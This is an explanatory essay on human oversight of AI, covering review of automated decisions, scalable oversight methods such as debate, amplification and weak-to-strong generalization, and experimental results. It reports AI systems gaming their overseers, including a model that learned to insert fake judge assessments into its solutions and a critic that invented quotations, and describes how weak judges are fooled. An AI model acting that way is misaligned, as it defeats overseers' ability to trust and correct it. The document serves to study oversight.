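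A benefits agency could apply the same reasoning and review only refusals, because a wrongful refusal may leave a disabled person without an income, and the agency can more easily bear the cost of a wrongful payment.

Review also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a case where a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. If the check catches every error and adds none, it saves time overall only when more than 27/600, or 4.5 per cent, of the drafts are wrong. The reviewers in the paper's experiment were AI models, and checking more had diminishing returns. They caught 32 per cent of the planted errors when they looked up one line of the accounts, 48 per cent with three lines and all of them with nine. If people work similarly, short checks of many files would catch more errors per hour than long checks of a few.

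The error rate isn't constant either. A faulty update could make a system that is usually 99.9 per cent accurate refuse everyone from one town. A person overseeing the system might stop that within the hour, even if they slightly lower its accuracy on ordinary days. This is a good reason to have someone monitor the system, but they don't need to reconsider every decision to do so.

Some reasons for human review, such as the claimant's dignity, have nothing to do with accuracy. An agency that relies on these reasons should still find out how many extra errors it is accepting, because those errors will affect other claimants.

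### Reviewers who lose the skill they need

This section has so far treated *d* and *f* as fixed, but reviewing a system's work instead of doing it may weaken a reviewer's ability. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The lawyer may gradually stop noticing when a draft leaves out something important, since that judgement comes from having drafted contracts.

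The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their clinics adopted it. After they had used AI routinely, their detection rate without it was 22.4 per cent, a relative fall of about a fifth. Doctors do better while the AI is switched on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, detection rates were 54.8 per cent with AI and 40.4 per cent without.

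The evidence of lost skill is weaker than the evidence of benefit. A before-and-after comparison of the same clinics can reflect changes in patients or workload, and Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing, not as an established effect. If the loss is real, it matters more for oversight than for everyday care, because an overseer needs the skill when the system is wrong or has broken down, while a doctor assisted by a working system may never need it.

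New staff could be worse off than experienced staff, because someone who has only ever reviewed the system's decisions never learned to make those decisions alone. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, just as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. For a benefits agency, this could mean that handlers decide a few claims each week before seeing the system's assessment. The agency would also learn how the handlers' unaided accuracy compares with the system's, which it needs to know before deciding whose decision should prevail when they disagree.

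### What has helped

Some of the strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it, and marked suspicious areas. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and that their reading workload was 44 per cent lower. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

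Radiologists can check a marked area by looking at it, but a diagnosis based on a long and untidy medical history is harder to check. Sánchez likewise finds gains in bounded detection tasks but not in open-ended reasoning. The radiology trial had no group in which AI read the images alone, so it shows that AI improved the radiologists' work, but not whether radiologists using AI did better than AI would have done alone.

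Sending reviewers the right cases can matter more than making them better reviewers. Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims and flags 1,000 of them as uncertain. It gets 200 of the flagged claims wrong and 18 of the other 9,000. Suppose also that a reviewer fixes half of the errors they see and wrongly changes 3 per cent of the correct decisions. Reviewing every claim would raise the total from 218 errors to about 400, while reviewing only the flagged claims would reduce it to 142.

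This works only if the system can identify which of its outputs are doubtful. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The system decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. This has made the combined decisions more accurate for some tasks.

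Changing when a reviewer sees the output may also help. A judge who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the facts that fit it. Making people think about a case before they see or accept the AI's answer seems to reduce this effect, although users like such systems less. Explanations and confidence scores are more popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

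Practice on a system's actual mistakes is probably more useful than general lessons about AI. Sterz and colleagues report that training has had inconsistent benefits, but they cite evidence that people who see a system's errors in training can become better at spotting them later. The physicians in Pakistan had studied AI in general and were still misled.

Evidence on workload is thinner. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses, and they wanted a clearer account of what their job was. Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into twelve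 design considerations, but did not measure whether following them helps people catch more errors. They also did not vary the number of answers, so an agency can't use the workshops to work out how many cases a reviewer can handle.

Reviewers rarely learn whether their interventions were right. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about this. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, and clear guidance on when to override. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments should test how people learn to work with an AI system. A reviewer who is poor at overruling the system on the first day might be much better after a hundred cases with feedback, and an experiment without feedback would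 miss the improvement.

Even a skilled reviewer sees one case at a time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose adding at least two further layers of oversight: developers who look for problems across many cases and can retrain the system, and compliance staff who enforce legal and contractual duties. Sánchez describes a system that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested it and found a problem that routine use had not revealed: given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the right patient only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

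## Supervising a system more capable than its supervisor

Researchers had planted the errors themselves, so they could count the ones that doctors and teachers missed. Alignment researchers study what to do when nobody has the correct answer in advance and the overseer cannot work it out.

The problem starts in training, where developers rely partly on judgements of an AI model's outputs. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers usually also train a reward model, a second model that predicts the ratings, because people cannot rate every output. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) write in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this method works very well when the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad.

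Suppose a water authority has an AI system write a 400-page safety report on a dam. The dam has two floodgates, and opening either one releases enough water. Each gate fails to open in 1 flood in 100, so the system multiplies the two figures and concludes that both fail in 1 flood in 10,000. Multiplying them is valid only if the failures are independent. Most gate failures are power failures, and a wiring diagram in an appendix shows that both gates run on the same generator, so the chance that both fail is close to 1 in 100.

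An engineer with one afternoon to spare rates two versions of an AI's report on a dam. The engineer finds the first clear and thorough and gives it 9 out of 10. The second traces the wiring and concludes that the dam needs a second generator, but it is longer and less reassuring, and the engineer gives it 8. Training on these ratings makes reports like the first more likely, because training rewards work that merely looks good if the judge can't tell it from good work.

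### How the term changed

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues used "scalable oversight" to describe the problem of supervising a system when thorough evaluation is impractical to do often. Their example was a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training attempt, so developers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can then score well by hiding the mess under a rug.

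The proposed remedies aimed to make the most of a limited number of careful judgements. For example, developers could reveal the true reward in only 10 per cent of attempts, and the robot would learn which easily observed signals predict it. But the user could always have checked the robot's work by looking under the rug.

A later guide, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), argued that safety replaces human effort as the issue for very capable general systems, because people may be unable to tell whether the system is acting in their interest. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) covers both the cost and the difficulty of evaluating AI systems. Recent work often focuses on the difficulty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), for example, includes supervisors less capable than the system they supervise.

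The water authority could solve the older problem, which is mainly the volume of material, by paying the engineer for three weeks of reading. Extra time does not solve the newer problem, because the engineer mainly lacks the expertise to judge the material.

### The condition for success

Training uses a supervision signal, such as a rating, label or verdict. A scalable oversight method succeeds if, for outputs the overseer cannot evaluate unaided, this signal tracks what the overseer would conclude with full understanding, and continues to do so when the system is optimised against the signal.

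An engineer with full understanding would have absorbed every page and diagram and would know all the relevant engineering. The engineer would still apply their own standards, including how much flood risk is acceptable. Most of this research leaves aside the separate question of whose standards should apply. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman describes a similar aim, that whenever people rely on a system's answer, it should ultimately rest on a point where a human fully understood why it was correct.

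The requirement about outputs the overseer cannot evaluate excludes easy successes. If the engineer could have checked a five-page report alone, a method's correct verdict on it is little evidence that the method works.

Optimisation matters because training searches for whatever scores well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Atari games. When researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent to maximise its predictions, the predicted score went up while the real game score collapsed. Similarly, a signal that agrees with experts on 95 per cent of ordinary dam reports could become useless once training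 has found the other 5 per cent.

When overseers don't understand something, nobody can directly observe what they would conclude if they fully understood it. Researchers therefore have to test oversight methods on tasks where someone else knows the answer.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues propose that the overseer should get help from copies of the AI system, and that the system should then learn from the result. For the dam report, this would work as follows:

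1. The engineer splits "Is the dam safe?" into smaller questions, such as how large a flood the report assumes and how often both gates fail.
2. Copies of the current model each answer one of these questions.
3. The engineer combines their answers into a verdict.
4. Developers train the model to give that verdict directly, without the splitting.
5. The engineer repeats the process with copies of the improved model.

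At first the model answers at random and the engineer does all the work. Once the model can answer simple questions, the engineer can use its help to handle slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too. If all goes well, the final model approximates a very large team of copies of the engineer. If every question splits into five, four levels of splitting give 625 small questions, each covering less than a page of the report on average.

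The method does not need the team to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one copy, the model still has something to learn from. But somebody has to ask the right questions. The pages about the first and second gates are both correct, and the flaw shows up only if someone asks whether the gates have anything in common. An engineer who never thinks to ask this could receive 625 correct answers and still reach the wrong verdict.

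Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and used a hand-written program to split up the puzzles. They acknowledge that this leaves open whether people can split up real tasks.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues propose that the overseer rate finished work with help from AI assistants that people have already trained on easier tasks. The developers might start with an assistant that finds every place where a report multiplies probabilities and lists the assumptions behind each multiplication. The engineer can check such lists for short reports, so ordinary ratings are enough to train this assistant.

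The assistant then helps the engineer rate full dam reports. Developers train a reward model on these assisted ratings and use it to train the system that writes the reports. That system can in turn help people evaluate something harder, such as a flood plan for every dam on a river.

In the basic form of amplification, the model learns to reproduce an answer that the human and the copies assemble. Under recursive reward modelling, it learns to produce whatever the assisted human rates highly. It may therefore find a better design than the team would have thought of, but also a flaw the team would never have looked for.

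The evaluation has to cover everything that matters. If nobody assesses the power supply, training may change that part of the report in any way. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits.

Mistakes may also accumulate. If the first assistant misses one kind of shared failure, the report writer may learn to make the same mistake and pass it on when it helps evaluate the river plan. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such errors grow or die out. If developers could keep them small, they could argue by induction that the whole chain is trustworthy, because the first assistant is trustworthy and each trustworthy assistant makes it possible to train the next. The human does a smaller share of the evaluation at each step, which matters for any law that requires a human decision.

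### Critiques written by AI

A simpler form of help is to have an AI system criticise the report and let the engineer decide whether the criticism is right. For example, the system might point out that page 212 treats the gate failures as independent, but the diagram in Appendix F shows one generator. The engineer then has to check two pages instead of 400.

This works only if the critic mentions the flaws it can detect. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) offers a way to measure whether it does. Suppose a model writes ten versions of the dam report. Researchers pick the best version twice, once by the model's own scores and once by the severity of the flaws it can point out to a person. If picking by score yields better reports, the scores reflect problems that the critiques leave out, and an engineer who sees only the critiques will miss them.

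Critics can also invent flaws. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of taking them on trust. An engineer who reads the critique without opening Appendix F still hasn't checked the report and is now trusting the critic instead.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, reverse the roles by having the weaker party write the critique and the stronger model revise its own answer. The engineer might not know whether the gates fail independently but could ask whether anyone had checked, and the model might then trace the wiring. This requires much less of the overseer than judging the whole report.

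Misleading critiques can make answers worse, so Jin and colleagues filter them before training. One of their filters keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct. Researchers can use this filter on mathematics problems with known solutions, but not on a dam report that nobody can grade. The method therefore does not yet fully meet the condition for success.

### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the rules in *AI safety via debate*. Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. That debater wins and the other loses, and developers train both to win.

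A debate about the dam might start with a defender claiming that the report is sound. The challenger objects that page 212 wrongly treats the gate failures as independent. The defender replies that each gate has its own motor and control cabinet. The challenger answers that one generator supplies both cabinets and cites the diagram. The engineer looks at the diagram and declares the challenger the winner.

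The debate covered very little of the report, leaving out even the concrete and the rainfall figures. Irving and colleagues compare a debate to a single path through a tree of all possible arguments. If the defender had a better reply, it would have used it, and if the challenger knew of a worse flaw, it would have started there. The path that two strong debaters choose is therefore evidence about the whole tree. This works only if a debater who abandons a line of argument loses and one refuted point is enough to decide the debate.

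Debate also makes up for a weakness of amplification. The engineer doesn't have to think of asking what the gates have in common, because the challenger wins by raising it. After training, the system can give its answers without a debate.

Supervision by debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard this as an empirical question for each kind of task. The debaters must also be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent cannot expose. If training makes both debaters honest, they might lose the ability to expose lies, and one could then start winning by lying again.

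### Why a short debate can settle a hard question

Suppose that, according to the report, water flows over the dam in 105 of 1,048,576 simulated floods. The engineer has time to check one simulation. The challenger disputes the total, so the defender must give separate counts for the first and second halves of the simulations, say 60 and 45. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the challenger picks it. The defender then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, one simulation remains, and the engineer checks it. A defender with the right total can give correct counts in every round and win.

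Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, makes this idea general. A judge with limited time is one whose work grows only as a fixed power of the length of the question. For a question of length 50, the cube of the length is 125,000, whereas 2 to the power of 50 is about a quadrillion, which is out of reach. Irving and colleagues show how the range of questions such a judge can settle grows with the number of statements:

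| Statements before the judge | When the answer is yes | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge can work it out alone | P |
| One | Some statement would convince the judge | NP |
| Two | Some statement would convince the judge whatever the reply | Σ₂P |
| As many as a fixed power of the question's length | The first debater can win whatever the second one does | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go that has a limit on the number of turns. A novice cannot work this out, but can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than P, though nobody has proved that it is larger at all.

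*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that any problem debate can decide can be decided by a debate in which the number of queries the judge makes to the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Squaring the length therefore only doubles the bound on the number of queries.

Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies. The judge in the theorem is an algorithm that never makes a mistake, and the debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. Real debaters have limits, which a debater arguing for a false answer can exploit.

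### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, often on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

One illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that the number has smaller factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can pick a value X and split the claim into two parts, that no factor lies below X and that none lies above it. At least one part must be false, but an honest opponent who could always tell which part was false could use that ability to find the factors.

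The same thing could happen with the dam. Suppose the defender supports its conclusion with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can find it. The challenger can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. If the engineer checks 20 steps at random, there is a 2 per cent chance that the wrong one is among them. But if all 1,000 steps are right, a dishonest challenger can make the same claim, and the engineer will see almost the same debate.

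Random checks work if an argument fails only when it contains many errors. If 100 of an argument's 1,000 steps had to be wrong before its conclusion failed, 20 random checks would find at least one bad step about 88 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust an argument only if it is robust in this way or small enough for the debaters to search. If the debaters have limited computation, the questions the method can settle shrink from the complexity class PSPACE to the much narrower class MA, which contains questions that a judge can settle by reading a short proof and making some random checks.

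One response is to have the debaters write out their arguments in full. In the protocols of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debater with the right answer can win using limited computation, but it has to produce the complete argument in a form that a human could judge. For the dam, that means justifying every assumption, even those about individual cables. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument that humans can judge may be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the version that AI systems can judge is short.

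### The prover-estimator reply

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but changes the opponent's task. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each, rather than find the false one. The prover must then choose one of these claims and argue that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither system can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

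In the obfuscated dam argument, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9 per cent probability. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37 per cent, so the argument fails. The prover would have to show that a particular estimate is unreasonable, which it cannot do because it can't locate the error either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using little more computation than the prover. An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can find a stable argument, one in which small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrects the error.

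The 1,000-step argument is unstable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 99.9 per cent undermines its conclusion. An argument from three independent tests, each enough on its own to show that the dam is safe, is much more stable. If each test is 90 per cent reliable, the conclusion has a probability of 99.9 per cent, and lowering each test's reliability to 89 per cent barely changes this figure.

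The protocol rejects true conclusions if the prover can find only unstable arguments for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, and for a dam that seems right. The authority might pay for an unnecessary generator, but it would not rely on gates that fail together. A wrong rejection is more serious when it also does harm, as when an agency refuses a valid benefit claim.

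### Learned knowledge

These protocols assume that the AI system's advantage over the judge is mostly that it can carry out more steps of reasoning. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that the advantage probably lies more in knowing facts about the world that people haven't learned. They point out that even a superhuman AI system runs on a physical computer, so it is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

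Barnes and Christiano had similarly distinguished reasoning step by step from generalising from data, and they thought that debate mainly verifies the first. Suppose a model has learned from sensor readings at 10,000 dams that a certain pattern of seepage tends to precede a collapse. It may be right about this dam even if it cannot argue for its conclusion from accepted engineering. The engineer could check how often its past warnings came true, but only for predictions whose outcomes are already known.

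Lechner and colleagues also object that most theory is about whether a debate can certify an answer and neglects whether training by debate leads a model to the right answers. They treat this training as a learning problem in which the debaters have to infer the judge's standards from verdicts. In one case they constructed, opposing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, however long training continues, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

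Their result about imperfect judges is more worrying. If a model could learn a problem with at most *d* mistakes when the judge is always right, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* × *d* when the judge errs in *k* rounds. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the best methods make about *k* mistakes plus terms that matter less as *k* grows. This is a worst-case result, so real training may go better, but developers cannot assume that a judge who is right 99 per cent of the time will produce a model that is right as often.

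### Weak-to-strong generalization

If a model has already learned what makes a dam safe, the overseer may not need to teach it or follow its reasoning. Burns and colleagues ask whether imperfect labels are enough to bring out what a strong model has learned. Suppose developers train a strong model on thousands of dam reports that junior engineers have labelled sound or flawed, often wrongly. The model might learn to predict the engineers' labels, mistakes included, or to recognise sound reports. Weak-to-strong generalization is how far the strong model outperforms the supervisor whose labels it learned from.

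The experiments use a small model as the supervisor, in three steps. Researchers train the small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy (weak performance). They train a strong model on the small model's labels (weak-to-strong performance). Then they train the same strong model on correct labels to see what it can do with good supervision (strong ceiling). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out the resulting measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

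PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the junior engineers label 60 per cent of reports correctly, the model trained on their labels 75 per cent, and the model trained on correct labels 90 per cent, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50 per cent. A PGR of zero means that the model is no better than its supervisor, and 100 per cent means that it does as well as the model trained on correct labels. A model with a high PGR can still make many errors. At a PGR of 80 per cent, the model in this example would mislabel 16 per cent of reports.

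The kind of error in the labels matters a great deal. If tired engineers mislabel reports at random, a model can learn to ignore the errors because they follow no pattern. If the engineers always overlook shared generators, the model is consistently trained to treat shared generators as fine. As one remedy, Burns and colleagues tried rewarding the strong model for being confident in its own predictions, so that it could depart from the labels. This helps only if those predictions are better than the labels.

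Burns and colleagues identify two reasons why their experiments may be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than the models in the experiments imitated a small model's mistakes. Today's models have also been trained on a great deal of competent human work, which may make the tested abilities easy to bring out, but no such examples exist for superhuman work. Superhuman work would also lack correct labels for measuring the ceiling, so nobody could calculate the PGR for it.

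### What the methods take for granted

Most of these methods assume that checking work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues state this assumption and note an exception. If a system answers only "yes" when asked whether a dam is safe, checking the answer is as hard as working it out. Asking for an explanation usually helps, because an explanation is easier to check than to write, but nobody can check an obfuscated argument. Weak-to-strong generalization requires less of the supervisor, but the supervisor's labels must still be right often enough to show the model which task the developers intended.

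The methods also depend on sound human judgement, both when the engineer splits questions and combines answers in amplification and at the final look at the wiring diagram in debate. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may accept a false claim because they already believe it, or may have to rule on a step whose terms they don't understand.

A human supervisor's occasional mistakes add up over many checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who questions an AI system about a claim, rejects it as soon as one check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. Suppose the person carries out each check correctly 99 per cent of the time, and each mistake makes a sound step look wrong. A sound report would then pass 100 checks only about 37 per cent of the time. With fewer checks, the person would accept more sound reports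 but also more flawed ones. Zhang and colleagues show that dividing a review into small checks can still be better than doing one large check, provided each small check is sufficiently easier to get right.

Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, training people to judge better, and finding out which questions people cannot judge reliably. A vote would correct one engineer's careless mistake, but if most engineers believed that gates with separate motors never fail together, the majority would vote for the flawed report.

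## What experiments on scalable oversight have shown

Researchers test oversight of systems that do not yet exist by giving a judge a task that the judge is too weak to do well, but whose answers the researchers know. They then measure how much closer the judge gets to those answers with help. They call this sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between the judge's and that of the specialists who supply the answers. They can express the result, like the PGR, as the share of the gap that the help closes.

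Debate also needs to help judges more than consultancy does to justify adding an opponent. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can often ask it questions.

The results depend heavily on how researchers make the judge weak. Some hide a text from the judge that the debaters can read, some use a smaller AI model as the judge, and some recruit people who don't know the subject. A hidden text is a poor stand-in for superhuman expertise because a debater can settle the question by quoting the right line, whereas an engineer reviewing a dam report may have every page and still be unable to tell what matters.

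Most experiments also score only the verdict, so they would count a debate as a success even if it misled the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can mislead a judge who reaches the right verdict by the way it frames true evidence. For example, the engineer might correctly rule that the dam needs a second generator, but believe that the rest of the dam is safe because the winning debater presented the fault as an isolated mistake.

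### Results up to 2024

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people answer difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. People with the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone.

Early experiments with short debates failed to make judges more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which people debated questions about stories the judges had not read. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent and that of AI judges from 48 to 76 per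 cent.

Both of these studies hid the text from the judge. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Some of the earlier gains had probably come from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge weigh it better.

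Burns and colleagues ran weak-to-strong experiments without debate, training GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 per cent of the performance gap between the two models when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions.

### Human and AI judges in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and several alternatives on 507 people. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words.

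The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably accept the false claim that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. A debate therefore had to change some judges' minds without misleading those who were already right.

The share of judges who chose the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. Among judges who talked to a single AI consultant, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, less than these changes suggest. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and chance could easily produce a nine-point difference between groups of that size.

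Debate corrected people more often than it misled them, which is encouraging. But judges were still wrong in more than 40 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and an agency could hardly rely on judgments with that error rate.

Voting helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers, giving more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting judges discuss the debate added nothing. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up only 28 per cent of the total. An overseer could act on those judgements and refer the rest to a better judge, if one were available.

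AI judges gained much less. Without planted beliefs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Most of the other models barely changed. In panels of copies of one model, members in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. The performance of AI judges matters because developers can't afford a human judge for every training example and will mostly use AI judges.

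### Debate as a source of training rewards

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's May 2026 study tested whether debate gives such an AI judge better labels for training. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, so a computer could check every label.

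Elasky and colleagues scored the judges on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. In one of the pairings where debate helped, the judge could solve 12.5 per cent of the puzzles alone and the debater could solve 62.5 per cent.

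Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, they endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This is the more useful improvement for training, because rewarding a bad answer teaches a model to repeat it, while failing to reward a good one only means the model learns a little less.

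Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94 to 99 per cent of the verdicts unchanged in those pairings, so a developer could leave them out to save computation. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap on the programming problems, which suggests that the benefit comes from independent criticism and not just from more computation.

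In the two failed pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge, the critic's presence seems to have led the judge to do less of its own checking. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers examined, one judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of those from consultancies, but in 16 to 31 per cent of those with a critic present. This looks a lot like automation bias in people.

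The main limitation of the May study is that nobody trained a model on the labels, so the study doesn't show whether the judge would remain reliable once a model was trained to score well with it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran that test at Google DeepMind and reported it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and was rewarded according to how many of eight judge votes were in its favor. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded according to the share of votes against the solution. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

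In the ordinary version, the model learned to insert comments disguised as the judge's own assessment into its solutions. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments when training was 30 per cent complete, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

Under debate, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher:

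| Source of reward | Highest share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between a weak judge and perfect supervision. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points. This seems right, because a developer without correct answers could not tell when accuracy had begun to fall, and so would not know when to stop training.

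In early debate runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer, and they think a critic will normally learn to fool the judge unless something restrains it. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain how a wiring diagram undermines a calculation 200 pages earlier.

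When the researchers weakened the judge further by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply to the critic fixed much of this problem. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference, which fits the May result on rebuttals.

It is unclear how far these results apply to human overseers. The judge and the trained model came from the same family and had similar training, while a person and a superhuman system would differ far more. The experiments also used mathematics, which has definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones where correctness is a matter of interpretation, as it is in most disputed benefit claims.

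### Weak critics of strong models

The newest weak-to-strong results come from Jin and colleagues, who tested weak critics on 60 competition mathematics problems. Working alone, the weak model solved 40 per cent and the strong model 71.7 per cent. The strong model solved 75 per cent, or two more problems, after revising its answers in response to the weak model's comments.

With another pair of models, the gain was similarly small on difficult science questions, from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent, but much larger on a test of following instructions, from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent.

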